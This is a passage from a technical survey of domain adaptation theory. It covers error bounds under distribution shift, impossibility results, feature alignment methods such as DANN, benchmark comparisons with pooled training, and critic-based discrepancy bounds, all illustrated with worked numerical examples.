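Aaronson and colleagues also ran an experiment on US census data. They trained linear models on about 81,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and tested them on about 59,000 Texans. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 columns each model used. Accuracy in Texas, averaged over the two classes, peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 700. On held-out Californians, the same models scored 87.5% and 87.6% respectively. Ordinary overfitting would have lowered accuracy in California too, so it doesn't explain the drop in Texas. The denser models used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. This result agrees with the theorem but doesn't test it, because the theorem's condition concerns the joint distribution of the relevant columns, and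 nobody knows which columns the correct rule uses.

### Keeping only classifiers with low source error

The worst pair in the shifted-interval example consists of two classifiers that do badly on the source. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, exclude such classifiers. Let H_r be the classifiers in H with a source error of at most r. For any r above λ and any h in H,

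R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + max ( R_T(h, h′) − R_S(h, h′) ) + λ, over all h′ in H_r

In the proof, h′ only has to stand for the best joint classifier h*. The source error of h* is at most λ, so h* is always in H_r. The formula also has no absolute value, so a fall in disagreement no longer raises the bound.

In the shifted-interval example, any r below 0.5 excludes the thresholds above 1. The classifier in use never disagrees with the remaining thresholds more often on the target than on the source, so the maximum is 0 and the bound is 0.05, which is the true error. If the target's correct threshold is 0.6, λ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.15, again equal to the true error. The original theorem gave 0.35.

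The restricted maximum also depends on the direction of transfer. Suppose one domain is uniform on [0.4, 0.6], the other is uniform on [0, 1], and the correct threshold is 0.5 in both. Half the HΔH-divergence is 0.8 in either direction. With the narrow domain as the source, the restricted maximum is 0, because a classifier that does well near the threshold also does well elsewhere. With the wide domain as the source, a learned threshold of 0.45 has a source error of 0.05 and a target error of 0.25. As r approaches 0, only the correct threshold remains as h′, and the bound is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, which equals the target error.

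Some of Zhang and colleagues' examples show forced slack instead. In one, the inputs are points in a square, the classifiers are straight lines, and the correct rule separates left from right. One domain covers the whole square and the other only a horizontal segment through its centre. With the square as source and the segment as target, the restricted maximum is 0 for r below ¼. With the segment as source and the square as target, it is 1 for any r, because every line that crosses the segment at its midpoint fits the source perfectly. Two such lines can disagree on almost the whole square, and which one is right can't be determined from any amount of source data.

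Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, apply the same restriction to divergences such as KL. For a classifier h′ in H_r, let p_S and p_T be the rates at which h and h′ disagree on the source and the target. With the 0-1 loss, their KL version takes the largest value of

p_T · ln( p_T / p_S ) + (1 − p_T) · ln( (1 − p_T) / (1 − p_S) )

over the h′ for which p_T is larger than p_S. Call this D_r. The bound is

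R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D_r / C₁ + C₂ · A + λ_r

where A is the largest p_S for any h′ in H_r, and λ_r is the lowest joint error in H_r. A condition links the two constants. If both h and the classifiers in H_r have source errors near 0, C₁ can be about 1.26 with C₂ close to 1.

For the wide source and the narrow target, with r = 0, D_r is 0.225 and A is 0.05. The bound is 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.28, against a true error of 0.25. Their unrestricted version searches all of H and adds the square root of twice the divergence, which gives 1.39. The plain difference gives a tighter bound than 0.28 here, so the argument for the KL version depends on sampling error. When r and the source error of h are small, the KL version's sample terms shrink at a rate closer to 1/n than to 1/√n.

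Wang and Mao's worked example is less convincing. The source is uniform on [0, 1], the target is uniform on [0, 2], and H contains the thresholds from 0 to ½, with ½ the correct threshold. They report that restricting H cuts the added term from 0.36 to 0.038. But every classifier in this H disagrees with the correct one half as often on the target as on the source, so by their definition D_r is 0 even without the restriction, when H_r = H. The improvement comes from ignoring decreases in disagreement from source to target, not from restricting H.

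A small r excludes more bad classifiers, but it can also exclude the best joint classifier, which can make λ_r larger than λ. Measuring λ or λ_r requires target labels, so choosing a small r means assuming that the classifier that works on the target also works on the source.

### Ratios instead of differences

An additive bound can't go below the source error, and its distance term stays the same however well the classifier does on the source. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, compare the two errors by their ratio. The excess error of a classifier is its error minus the lowest error that any classifier in H has on the same domain. A number ρ is a transfer exponent if some constant C satisfies

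(excess target error)^ρ ≤ C · (excess source error), for every h in H

If ρ is 1, the excess target error is at most C times the excess source error. Suppose the source is uniform on [0, 2], the target is uniform on [0, 1], and the correct threshold is 0.5. Then ρ is 1 and C is 2, so a source error of 0.01 implies a target error of at most 0.02. In the same example, a classifier's rate of disagreement with the correct classifier can differ by as much as 0.25 between source and target. An additive bound that includes the maximum of this difference never falls below 0.25, even with unlimited source data.

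In the shifted-interval example, C is 1.4 and the bound is 0.07. The constant depends on direction, as it should, and is 5 from the wide domain to the narrow one and 1 in reverse.

The exponent is larger when the source has few inputs near the correct threshold. If that threshold is 0, the target is uniform on [0, 1] and the source density is 2x, a classifier with threshold t has source error t² and target error t. The exponent is 2, so a source error of 0.01 means a target error of 0.1. Without label noise, and ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 source examples then give about the same target error as 100 target examples.

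Exponents below 1 describe sources whose data are concentrated near the threshold. In an example from Hanneke and Kpotufe with an exponent of ½, a classifier with a source error of 0.05 has a target error of 0.005. They use it to show that restricting the maximum to good classifiers does not fully solve the problem, because a bound that adds a difference to the source error would still be at least 0.05.

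These results assume that the best classifier for the source is also the best for the target. Labels can still change in some ways, for example by being noisier at the new hospital. If the assumption fails, the bound must also include the excess target error of the source's best classifier. Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove that no algorithm can beat the rate given by the exponent on all pairs of domains with that exponent, except by logarithmic factors. This result concerns only rates, and a numerical guarantee also requires C, which depends on the target.

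In *Help Me Help You* (2024), Hanneke and Kpotufe define the weak modulus of transfer at ε as the largest excess target error of any classifier in H whose excess source error is at most ε. Many published distances are upper bounds on this modulus, so replacing one with another can remove only the gap between the distance and the modulus. In the shifted-interval example, the modulus at 0.05 is 0.05. In the red-pixel example, the modulus at 0 is 0 if H contains only one-feature rules, and 1 if H also contains the exclusive-or.

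### Slack that no proof can remove

The last value is 1 because the exclusive-or fits the source perfectly. Suppose the classifier in use is "feature 1" and the analyst can't rule out the exclusive-or as the correct rule.

| | Source inputs | Source labels | Target inputs | Target labels | Target error of "feature 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule is feature 1 | Feature 2 is 0 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 is 1 | Feature 1 | 0 |
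| Correct rule is the exclusive-or | Feature 2 is 0 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 is 1 | Opposite of feature 1 | 1 |

The source data and the target inputs are the same in both cases, so any bound computed from them is also the same, and it must be 1 to be valid in both. The HΔH bound of 1, which was loose for one-feature rules only because of the proof, is now the best possible.

The usual assumptions don't distinguish the two cases. Covariate shift holds in both because one rule labels both domains, and λ is 0 in both because H contains the correct rule. Restricting H to classifiers with zero source error keeps the exclusive-or, and no finite transfer exponent exists.

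Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that this problem is general. One theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough for adaptation to succeed if the distance is large. The proof constructs two targets with opposite labels that no algorithm can tell apart without target labels. Any classifier's errors on the two targets add up to 1. So for any algorithm, one of the two targets gives an error of at least ½ with a probability of at least ½. More source data or unlabelled target data doesn't change this.

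Another theorem shows that covariate shift and a small distance are not enough to guarantee a low target error if λ may be large. For the two rounding devices, half the HΔH-divergence is only 0.002. But the devices never report the same number, so if every source patient is healthy, covariate shift holds whether the target patients are all healthy or all ill. The classifier "always healthy" has a target error of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

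An analyst without target labels needs to assume something about both the distance and λ. Assuming that both are small is enough, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing. But the theorems concern the worst case among all pairs of domains, so they don't show that a large distance makes the error large for a particular pair. In the red-pixel example with one-feature rules, the distance is large but the error is not.

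Importance weighting has the same limitation. In another of their examples, the source is uniform on [0, 1] and the target is uniform on [0.99, 1]. The source labels are "yes" except between 0.97 and 0.99, and each classifier predicts "yes" below a cutoff and "no" above it. Ordinary training puts the cutoff at 0.97, so the classifier predicts "no" for every target input. If the target labels are "yes", as covariate shift implies, its target error is 1, and weighting the source examples to resemble the target reduces the error to 0. If the target labels are "no", ordinary training has a target error of 0 and weighting raises it to 1. λ is 0.02 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, and the distance is 0.99 in both.

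Later results support this. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that the number of examples needed can grow without limit with the number of possible inputs, even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related. In *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) prove that the target error is at least the mismatch between the two labelling rules, minus both the source error and the distance between the domains. If the target in the shifted-interval example reversed its labels, the mismatch would be 1, the source error 0.05 and the total variation 0.2. The target error would be at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.75, and the actual error would be 0.95. A lower bound like this can show that a high upper bound is not loose, but only when target labels are available to measure the mismatch.

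### The assumption behind each tighter bound

Each remedy lowers the bound by excluding some targets that would otherwise fit the data. The table gives the resulting bounds with unlimited data, for the learned threshold of 0.45 and for the classifier "feature 1".

| Bound | Assumption about the target | Shifted interval | Red pixel, one-feature rules | Red pixel, exclusive-or possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
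| HΔH-divergence | λ is 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Few features | The correct rule is sparse, and the features it uses do not shift | No guarantee near 0 | 0 | 0 only if the correct rule ignores feature 2 |
| Low source error only | λ is 0, so the correct rule also has low source error | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Transfer exponent | The source's best classifier is best on the target, and C is known | 0.07 | 0 | No finite bound |

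The interval's true error is 0.05, and the red pixel's is 0 when the label is feature 1. The lower bounds in the table are only as reliable as the assumptions in the second column, and unlabelled images can't fully confirm any of those assumptions.

A few target labels can show which candidate predictor is correct. In the red-pixel example, the source data leave two candidates, "feature 1" and the exclusive-or, which give opposite answers on every target input, so one correctly labelled target image decides between them. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024) develop a theory of when combining source and target data works better than using either alone. Source data narrow H down to a few candidates, and target data remove those that rely on features such as the red pixel. They also prove that with a convex loss over a convex class, as in linear regression, the combined data guarantee no better rate,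 apart from constants, than the more useful of the two data sets alone.

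## Shrinking the distance by training the features

So far, the distance has been a fixed property of two domains. A neural network can change it, because its last layer classifies features that the earlier layers compute from the input, and training determines those features. If we apply Ben-David and colleagues' theorem to the features instead of the raw inputs, training can lower the distance term as well as the source error. This idea, called domain alignment, is the main practical use of the bound.

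### Training against a domain classifier

The best-known alignment method is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin and Lempitsky proposed in 2015. As Sicilia and colleagues describe it, the network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, a label classifier predicts the label from those numbers, and a domain classifier estimates the probability d that the image came from the target. In domain adaptation, each training step goes as follows:

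1. Take a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images, and compute their features.
2. Compute the label loss on the source images.
3. Compute the domain loss, which is −ln(1 − d) for a source image and −ln d for a target image, averaged over both batches.
4. Adjust the label classifier to lower the label loss, and the domain classifier to lower the domain loss.
5. Adjust the extractor to lower the label loss minus α times the domain loss.

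The number α sets how much alignment counts. In step 5, the extractor learns features that help predict the label but not the domain. A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier combines steps 4 and 5 in a single pass. It leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back.

If the domain classifier does no better than chance, the domain loss is ln 2, or 0.69, and the estimated divergence is 0. This estimate can be too low because training has tuned the extractor to defeat this particular classifier. A fairer test is to freeze the features and train a new, stronger domain classifier on them.

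In domain generalization there are no target images for step 1. Sicilia and colleagues study a version in which the domain classifier guesses which of the k sources an image came from, so the extractor learns to make the sources look alike. They point out that Ben-David and colleagues' theorem does not justify this, since it contains no distances between sources. The mixture bound does contain such a term, the spread of the sources ε, but a shorter proof removes it. Both versions keep the gap to the target, γ, which aligning the sources does not directly reduce.

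### The joint error on the new features

Zhao and colleagues start with an extractor that maps every image to the same point. The distance between any two domains is then zero, but the features are useless. This failure would show up as high source error, so they construct a second case in which the source error is also low.

The source is uniform on [−1, 0], and the correct label is "yes" above −½. The target is uniform on [1, 2], and the correct label is "yes" below 3/2. A classifier that answers "yes" between −½ and 3/2 is right in both domains, so λ is 0. Suppose the extractor adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones. The features are then uniform on [0, 1] in both domains, so the distance is 0. But a feature above ½ means "yes" in the source and "no" in the target, and the reverse is true below ½. Any answer a classifier gives for a feature is therefore wrong in exactly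 one domain, so its two errors always sum to 1, and a classifier with no source error is wrong on the whole target.

The theorem still holds because λ on the new features is 1, but training measures only the other two terms, which are both 0.

The same thing can happen in the shifted-interval example, where the source is uniform on [0, 1], the target is uniform on [0.2, 1.2], and the correct threshold is 0.5. Suppose the extractor drops the whole-number part of the input, so that 1.1 becomes 0.1. The target inputs above 1 fill the gap between 0 and 0.2, and the features have the same distribution in both domains.

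| | Raw inputs | New features |
|---|---|---|
| Source error of the threshold 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Half the HΔH-divergence | 0.2 | 0 |
| Joint error λ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bound | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True target error | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Features between 0 and 0.2 are now labeled "no" in the source and "yes" in the target, which causes the joint error of 0.2. The part of the bound that an analyst can estimate falls from 0.25 to 0.05, while the true error rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

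The extractor causes this by giving two different inputs, 0.1 and 1.1, the same feature. Such non-invertible features can't decrease the joint error if the original class already contains every classifier that the network can build on them, but they may leave it unchanged. Johansson and colleagues studied these features in 2019, and Sicilia and colleagues report their result less precisely, as saying that the features always increase the joint error. In the red-pixel example, an extractor that drops the pixel is also non-invertible. If the label is feature 1, the distance falls from 1 to 0, λ stays at 0, and the bound falls from 1 to 0, as intended. If the correct rule is the exclusive-or, the same extractor raises λ from 0 to 1. Nobody can tell the two cases apart without target labels.

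According to *Barycentric-alignment and Reconstruction Loss Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), most alignment methods treat the joint error as a constant. The paper's bound replaces the joint error with a labelling term that does not depend on the features and a reconstruction loss, which measures how well a second network can recover the input from its features. The reconstruction loss penalises an extractor for discarding information. In the shifted-interval example, a decoder that returns the feature unchanged recovers every source input but is off by 1 on a fifth of the target inputs, for an average target error of 0.2.

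But that error shows up only on target inputs, and the bound needs the reconstruction loss on the unseen domain. With the first source alone, the loss would be zero and the error would go undetected. A second source with inputs above 1 would reveal it. Lyu and colleagues report that their method beat other theory-guided methods by 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points on average over four benchmarks.

### When the classes are not equally common

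Alignment also causes errors when the domains have different shares of each label. Suppose that 50% of source patients and 90% of target patients are ill, and that the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains. Any classifier on those features then labels the same share p of patients as ill in both. Its error is at least the difference between p and 0.5 on the source, and at least the difference between p and 0.9 on the target. The two errors sum to at least 0.4 whatever p is, so a classifier that is always right on the source is wrong on at least 40% of the target.

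Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind:

R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≥ ½ · ( d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features) )²

Here d_JS is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their even mixture. The bound applies when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. If 50% of patients are ill in one domain and 90% in the other, the mixture has 70% ill patients and the divergence is 0.147 with base-2 logarithms. The feature distance is 0, so the bound is 0.07. Natural logarithms would give 0.05, but Zhao and colleagues state that the divergence lies between 0 and 1, which is its range in base 2.

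The published bound is therefore more than five times weaker than the direct argument, although its proof nearly contains that argument. One line of the proof shows that a classifier's error is at least the difference between the true share of positives and the share it predicts. Later steps replace this difference with a Jensen–Shannon distance, which greatly weakens the bound. The direct argument also covers imperfect alignment, because the predicted shares can differ between the domains by at most the total variation between the feature distributions. If the total variation is 0.1, the errors sum to at least 0.3.

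Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound is not the tightest possible. In their interval example, half of the inputs in each domain are labeled "yes", so the bound is 0 even though the errors in the two domains sum to 1.

In the X-ray collections, pneumonia is much more common at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at NIH (1.2%), so perfectly aligned features would make the errors at the two hospitals sum to at least 0.33. A classifier that always answers "no pneumonia" has errors that sum to 0.354, so perfect alignment would leave almost no room for a useful classifier. If both hospitals are sources, their labels make this damage visible in the training error, but if one of them is the target, the damage goes unseen.

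Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on four pairs of digit datasets with different label shares. Target accuracy rose within about ten iterations, then declined slowly while source accuracy kept improving. This is consistent with the lower bound, although other problems with adversarial training could produce the same curve.

### Aligning within each class

The main reply to these results came from a group that included three of the same researchers. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, propose to match the features of each class separately. Ill patients should look alike in both domains, and so should healthy ones, but the shares of ill and healthy patients may differ. They call this condition generalized label shift. Where it holds, every classifier on the features satisfies

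R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≤ 2 · (highest error on any single class in the source)

If a classifier errs on 10% of the ill and 10% of the healthy source patients, its two errors sum to at most 0.2, half the minimum of 0.4 for ordinary alignment. Lower class errors would reduce the sum further.

Without target labels, nobody can match the classes directly. The method instead gives each source example a weight equal to its class's share in the target divided by its share in the source, and aligns the target features with the reweighted source features. In the example, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for ill patients and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for healthy ones. To estimate them, the analyst counts how often each class gets each prediction in the source and how often each prediction occurs in the target. The classifier with 10% errors calls 82% of target patients ill. Let w₁ be the weight for ill patients and w₀ the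 weight for healthy ones. Then

0.45 · w₁ + 0.05 · w₀ = 0.82

0.05 · w₁ + 0.45 · w₀ = 0.18

The solution gives the correct weights, w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2. With real samples, solving such equations can be numerically unstable, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues find the non-negative weights that best fit the equations.

They added the weights to DANN and two other alignment methods. All three improved, most where the label shares differed greatly. One of the three already gives the domain classifier the network's predictions along with the features, but they show that the lower bound still applies to it. They also extend the bound to any number of classes.

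The estimate of the weights relies on generalized label shift, which is itself an assumption about target labels. In Zhao and colleagues' interval example, a perfect source classifier predicts "yes" for half of the target inputs, so the estimated weights are both 1 and reweighting changes nothing. The features look perfectly aligned, but the target error is still 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching the reweighted features is enough if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in both domains. The interval example violates this condition because the two classes swap regions.

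Sicilia and colleagues note that nobody knows how much non-invertible features raise the joint error in practice, and that it is hard to check whether the condition for the lower bound holds. They therefore assume that the joint error stays small, but recommend the reweighted method when label shares are known to differ a lot.

### Benchmarks against pooled training

The theory shows that alignment can fail, but experiments are needed to tell whether it usually helps. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave the first convincing answer in 2020. They built DomainBed, a test suite that evaluates methods on the same data sets with the same networks and tuning procedure, all of which had varied between earlier papers. When carefully tuned, plain pooled training did as well as the specialised methods, none of which beat it by more than one percentage point on average.

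Yeom and colleagues quote accuracies on PACS of 85.5% for pooled training and 83.7% for DANN. On Terra Incognita, which contains animal photographs from camera traps, *DGSAM* (2025) lists 46.1% for pooled training, 46.7% for DANN and 45.8% for a version of DANN that aligns the sources class by class. These differences are much smaller than the variation between camera locations, where the accuracy of pooled training ranged from 36% to 57%.

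The strongest alignment method in the early results was CORAL, which matches the covariances of the features across domains. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) and *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) both ran it again, alongside pooled training, when testing their own methods. Each cell below gives the accuracy of pooled training and then of CORAL, in percent.

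| Benchmark | Earlier published figures | *Common Principal Component Networks* | *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 / 86.2 | – | 83.8 / 83.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 / 68.7 | 67.1 / 67.3 | 66.6 / 66.0 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 / 47.6 | 49.0 / 41.6 | 47.2 / 43.8 |
| DomainNet | – | – | 41.6 / 39.2 |

CORAL was ahead on all three benchmarks in the earlier figures. In the new runs it was level on PACS and OfficeHome and clearly behind on the other two. Neither team had a stake in which of the two baselines did better. On Terra Incognita, CORAL went from 1.5 points ahead to 7.4 points behind, and a reversal that large suggests it is sensitive to training details.

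Results outside the usual photo benchmarks are similar. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested training objectives on motion-sensor data in two settings. In one, no alternative was significantly better than pooled training and several were significantly worse. In the other, no differences were significant. The best alternative, *ERM++* (2023), is a better-tuned form of pooled training, and its gain of 0.8 points was not significant.

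*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) froze the pretrained part of the network so that differences in accuracy would come from the training objective. Three methods that impose one fixed kind of invariance across domains showed no consistent improvement over pooled training. The paper's own method, which adapts the invariance to the data, gained 2.1 to 4.2 points on three benchmarks. This result favours choosing carefully what to align, but it comes from the method's developers and needs independent replication.

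*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) argues that pooled training is provably suboptimal when the relationship between inputs and labels differs from one domain to another, and that a learner can do better by using information about the domain. Alignment instead removes that information from the features. *ERM++* similarly objects that features trained to be the same in all the sources may leave out signals that matter in a new domain.

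### A smaller gap with a higher error

Alignment can shrink the gap between source and target error while increasing the target error. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, found this pattern in published results on WILDS, a benchmark of real distribution shifts. The alignment method CORAL had a smaller gap between familiar and unseen domains than pooled training on seven of nine tasks, but pooled training was more accurate on the unseen domains, also on seven of nine. For example, suppose a model has errors of 5% on the sources and 15% on the target, a gap of 10 points. An aligned model with errors of 12% and 17% has a gap of 5 points but a higher error on both the sources and the target.

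Sener and Koltun see this as a problem of optimisation. Training minimises the sum of the source error and an alignment penalty, so it can lower the penalty by letting the source error rise. They propose minimising the penalty only among models whose source error is already as low as training can make it. In practice, they limit how far each training step can depart from the ordinary one, and tighten the limit as training goes on. This improved CORAL and two other methods. They say the method makes sense only if one model can do well on the seen and unseen domains together, which amounts to assuming a small joint error.

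Their finding also affects how to read the evidence for alignment from Yeom and colleagues, who recorded the alignment loss and the gap between target and source error every ten training steps on VLCS and found that the two were correlated. A method can shrink that gap by increasing its source error, so the correlation does not show that a lower alignment loss means a lower target error.

The distance between the sources and the target also matters. *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2021) extends the trade-off of Zhao and colleagues to several sources and an unseen target. If the target's label proportions differ from those of the pooled sources, a model with low source error and closely aligned sources must have either a large distance between sources and target or a high target error.

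They tested this on coloured digits with two possible labels, where colour agreed with the label in 60% to 100% of images, depending on the source. Alignment helped on a target where colour agreed with the label 70% of the time, until it became too strong and lowered accuracy on the sources as well. On a target where the agreement was 5%, the models trained without alignment did best, but even those did worse than a coin flip because colour had become misleading.

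### Does the distance predict accuracy?

The most direct way to test whether the bound is useful for choosing features is to measure its terms on many models and compare them with accuracy on a new domain. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) did this with about 12,000 networks in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They used only pooled training, on PACS, VLCS and a set of rotated digits, with 100 random training settings for each choice of source domains. They measured the terms on half of the target images and accuracy on the other half.

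Error on held-out source images predicted target error well, but models with the same source error still differed widely on the target. The theory had limited power to explain these differences. The joint error λ on the learned features was mostly small, as the theory assumes, so it was not the reason. Many networks did well on the target even though a classifier could easily tell source features from target features. The bound was loose for these networks because the distance term was large but their target error was not.

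*ERM++* cites this study as evidence that distance correlates weakly with accuracy. That holds for the class-based divergences, but Vedantam and colleagues found that the maximum mean discrepancy predicted accuracy well. Measures that don't come from a bound, such as the uncertainty of the network's predictions, also predicted it well. The maximum mean discrepancy may have done better than the divergences because it responds less to small differences that a trained domain classifier can detect. Like the divergences, it requires inputs from the target, so it can help choose between models only after a new hospital has sent its images.

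## Tightening the bound for one trained classifier

The HΔH-divergence is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers in H, but a hospital needs a bound for only the model it uses. Rosenfeld and Garg fix that model as one member of the pair and search only for the other, which they call the critic. Their bound relies on an assumption about the correct labels.

### An identity and an assumption

Let h be the trained model and h′ any other classifier. The disagreement discrepancy is how much more often the two disagree on the target than on the source:

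Δ(h, h′) = R_T(h, h′) − R_S(h, h′)

Suppose that a single rule f gives the correct label in both domains. The model's error on a domain is then its rate of disagreement with f, so

R_T(h) = R_S(h) + Δ(h, f)

This is an identity, so it has no slack. But Δ(h, f) depends on the target labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace f with a critic that they train to make the discrepancy as large as possible. They assume that

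Δ(h, f) ≤ Δ(h, h′)

for the critic h′ that training finds. If f belongs to the class of critics and the search finds the maximum, this is always true. Otherwise it is an assumption that some simple critic does at least as much damage as the correct labels do. It has to hold only for the model in use, not for every classifier in H.

To estimate the terms, take n_S labelled source examples and n_T unlabelled target inputs that played no part in training the model or the critic. With probability at least 1 − δ,

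R_T(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T) )

where the hats mark averages over these samples. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. A target input contributes 1 if the critic disagrees with the model and 0 if not. A source example contributes 1 if the model is wrong and the critic agrees with it, −1 if the model is right and the critic disagrees, and 0 otherwise. Its range is twice as wide, which produces the factor of 4.

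For δ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples from each domain, the sample term is 0.03. With 1,000 target images it is 0.06, and with 68, the size of the smallest target sets in the experiments, it is 0.19. The sample term doesn't grow with the richness of the critic class, because the critic is fixed before the held-out examples are used. A richer class does raise the discrepancy.

Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so the theorem is useful only if the assumption is easier to judge than the bound. They defend the assumption by arguing that nobody chooses the correct labels to make a particular model fail. Experiments by others suggest that linear classifiers on a network's features can do well under shift, so the critics may include a rule close to the correct one.

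### Training the critic

1. Train the model on source data and freeze it.
2. Run source and target images through the model, and store either its features or its logits (the scores, one per class, from which it picks a label).
3. Train a linear classifier on these numbers. On source images, use the usual classification loss with the model's own prediction as the label. On target images, use a loss that falls as the score of the model's prediction drops below the average of the other scores.
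4. Repeat with several random starts and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
5. Add the source error, the discrepancy and the sample term.

Choosing the largest discrepancy in step 4 can only raise the bound, so it doesn't make the bound less likely to hold. The computation takes little compute because the critic is a single linear layer.

Steps 2 and 3 need unlabelled inputs from the target, so nobody can compute this bound for a hospital until its images start to arrive.

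One earlier method trained a critic to disagree with the model by minimizing the negative of the usual classification loss. Rosenfeld and Garg show that this objective has no lower limit, so a critic can make it arbitrarily low on a few images while agreeing with the model on most of the rest. Their own loss replaces the rate at which the critic and the model agree on the target, and is always an upper bound on it.

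A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but a ten-class model has only ten logits, so there are fewer possible critics on logits than on features, and they usually give a smaller bound. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried keeping only the directions in which the features vary most. The bound fell as they kept fewer directions, until it dropped below the true error for many shifts.

They noticed that critics with too few directions learn slowly and unevenly, and used this to define a warning score. The score is the critic's highest agreement with the model on the source, divided by the sum of its starting agreement and the sizes of all the rises and falls before that peak. It equals 1 if the agreement only rises. Lower scores tended to go with bounds that were too low, but only roughly.

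### How the critics determine the bound

In the red-pixel example, the pixel (feature 2) is always 0 in the source and always 1 in the target. The model predicts feature 1 and makes no mistakes, but the HΔH bound is 1.

A linear critic can predict "feature 1 or feature 2", which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. This critic agrees with the model on every source input and disagrees on the half of the target inputs where feature 1 is 0. No linear critic has a larger discrepancy, so the bound is 0.5. The exclusive-or of the two features would disagree with the model on every target input, but it isn't linear.

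| Critics allowed | Worst critic | Bound | The bound is false if the correct rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature rules | None has a positive discrepancy | 0 | "Feature 1 or feature 2", or the exclusive-or |
| Linear rules | "Feature 1 or feature 2" | 0.5 | The exclusive-or |
| Linear rules and the exclusive-or | The exclusive-or | 1 | None |

All three candidate rules fit the source data perfectly, so the data give no basis for choosing between the rows. Choosing the critics means judging which rules are plausible. Aaronson and colleagues make a similar judgement when they favour rules that use few features.

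If any function can be a critic, the largest discrepancy is the total variation, as it is for the HΔH-divergence.

The method doesn't always tighten the bound. In the shifted-interval example, the worst critic predicts "no" for every input and has a discrepancy of 0.2, so the bound is 0.25, the same as the HΔH bound. The method penalizes this critic for disagreeing with the model, but not for being wrong on half of the source. Zhang, Long and colleagues exclude critics with high source error, which lowers the bound to 0.05.

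### Where the joint error went

The identity assumes that one rule labels both domains. If the target labels in the shifted-interval example were reversed, the critic bound would stay at 0.25, but the model's target error would rise to 0.95.

*ODD* states a version of the bound for the general case, which adds the joint error λ. It then sets λ to zero by assuming a common labelling rule, as Rosenfeld and Garg do. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the older theorem behind this version:

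R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + max ( R_T(h, f) − R_S(h, f) ) + λ, over all f in H

It requires no assumption about critics, but it does include λ.

Stavropoulos also proposes a quantity to replace the first two terms, the shift multiaccuracy error:

max ( R_T(h, f) − R_S(f) ), over all f in H

It subtracts each candidate f's error on the source labels instead of f's disagreement with the model. Let f* be the classifier that attains λ. The target error of h is at most R_T(h, f*) + R_T(f*). Subtracting and adding R_S(f*) gives R_T(h, f*) − R_S(f*) plus R_S(f*) + R_T(f*). The first difference is at most the new quantity, and the remaining sum is λ.

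The new bound is never looser than the older theorem's, because R_S(h, f) is at most R_S(h) + R_S(f). If there is no shift and the best classifier errs on 10% of inputs, the older theorem gives that classifier a bound of 30%, while a predictor trained to make the new quantity close to zero has a bound of about 20%. In the red-pixel example the two bounds are equal, because the model makes no source mistakes. Computing the new quantity for a neural network still requires a search over f, and an incomplete search underestimates it.

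Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, had already used other models in place of the missing target labels. Their "check models" are networks trained to do well on the source while aligning the two domains' features. The target error of h is at most the largest disagreement on the target between h and any check model, plus the lowest target error of any check model. The second term can't be observed, so the method works only if alignment has produced at least one check model with low target error. Rosenfeld and Garg add that the method has many settings to tune and doesn't scale to modern networks.

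### Results on eleven image benchmarks

Rosenfeld and Garg tested their bound on 11 image benchmarks, including satellite photographs and tissue slides from different hospitals. They trained networks in several ways, some of which used unlabelled target images, and set δ to 0.01.

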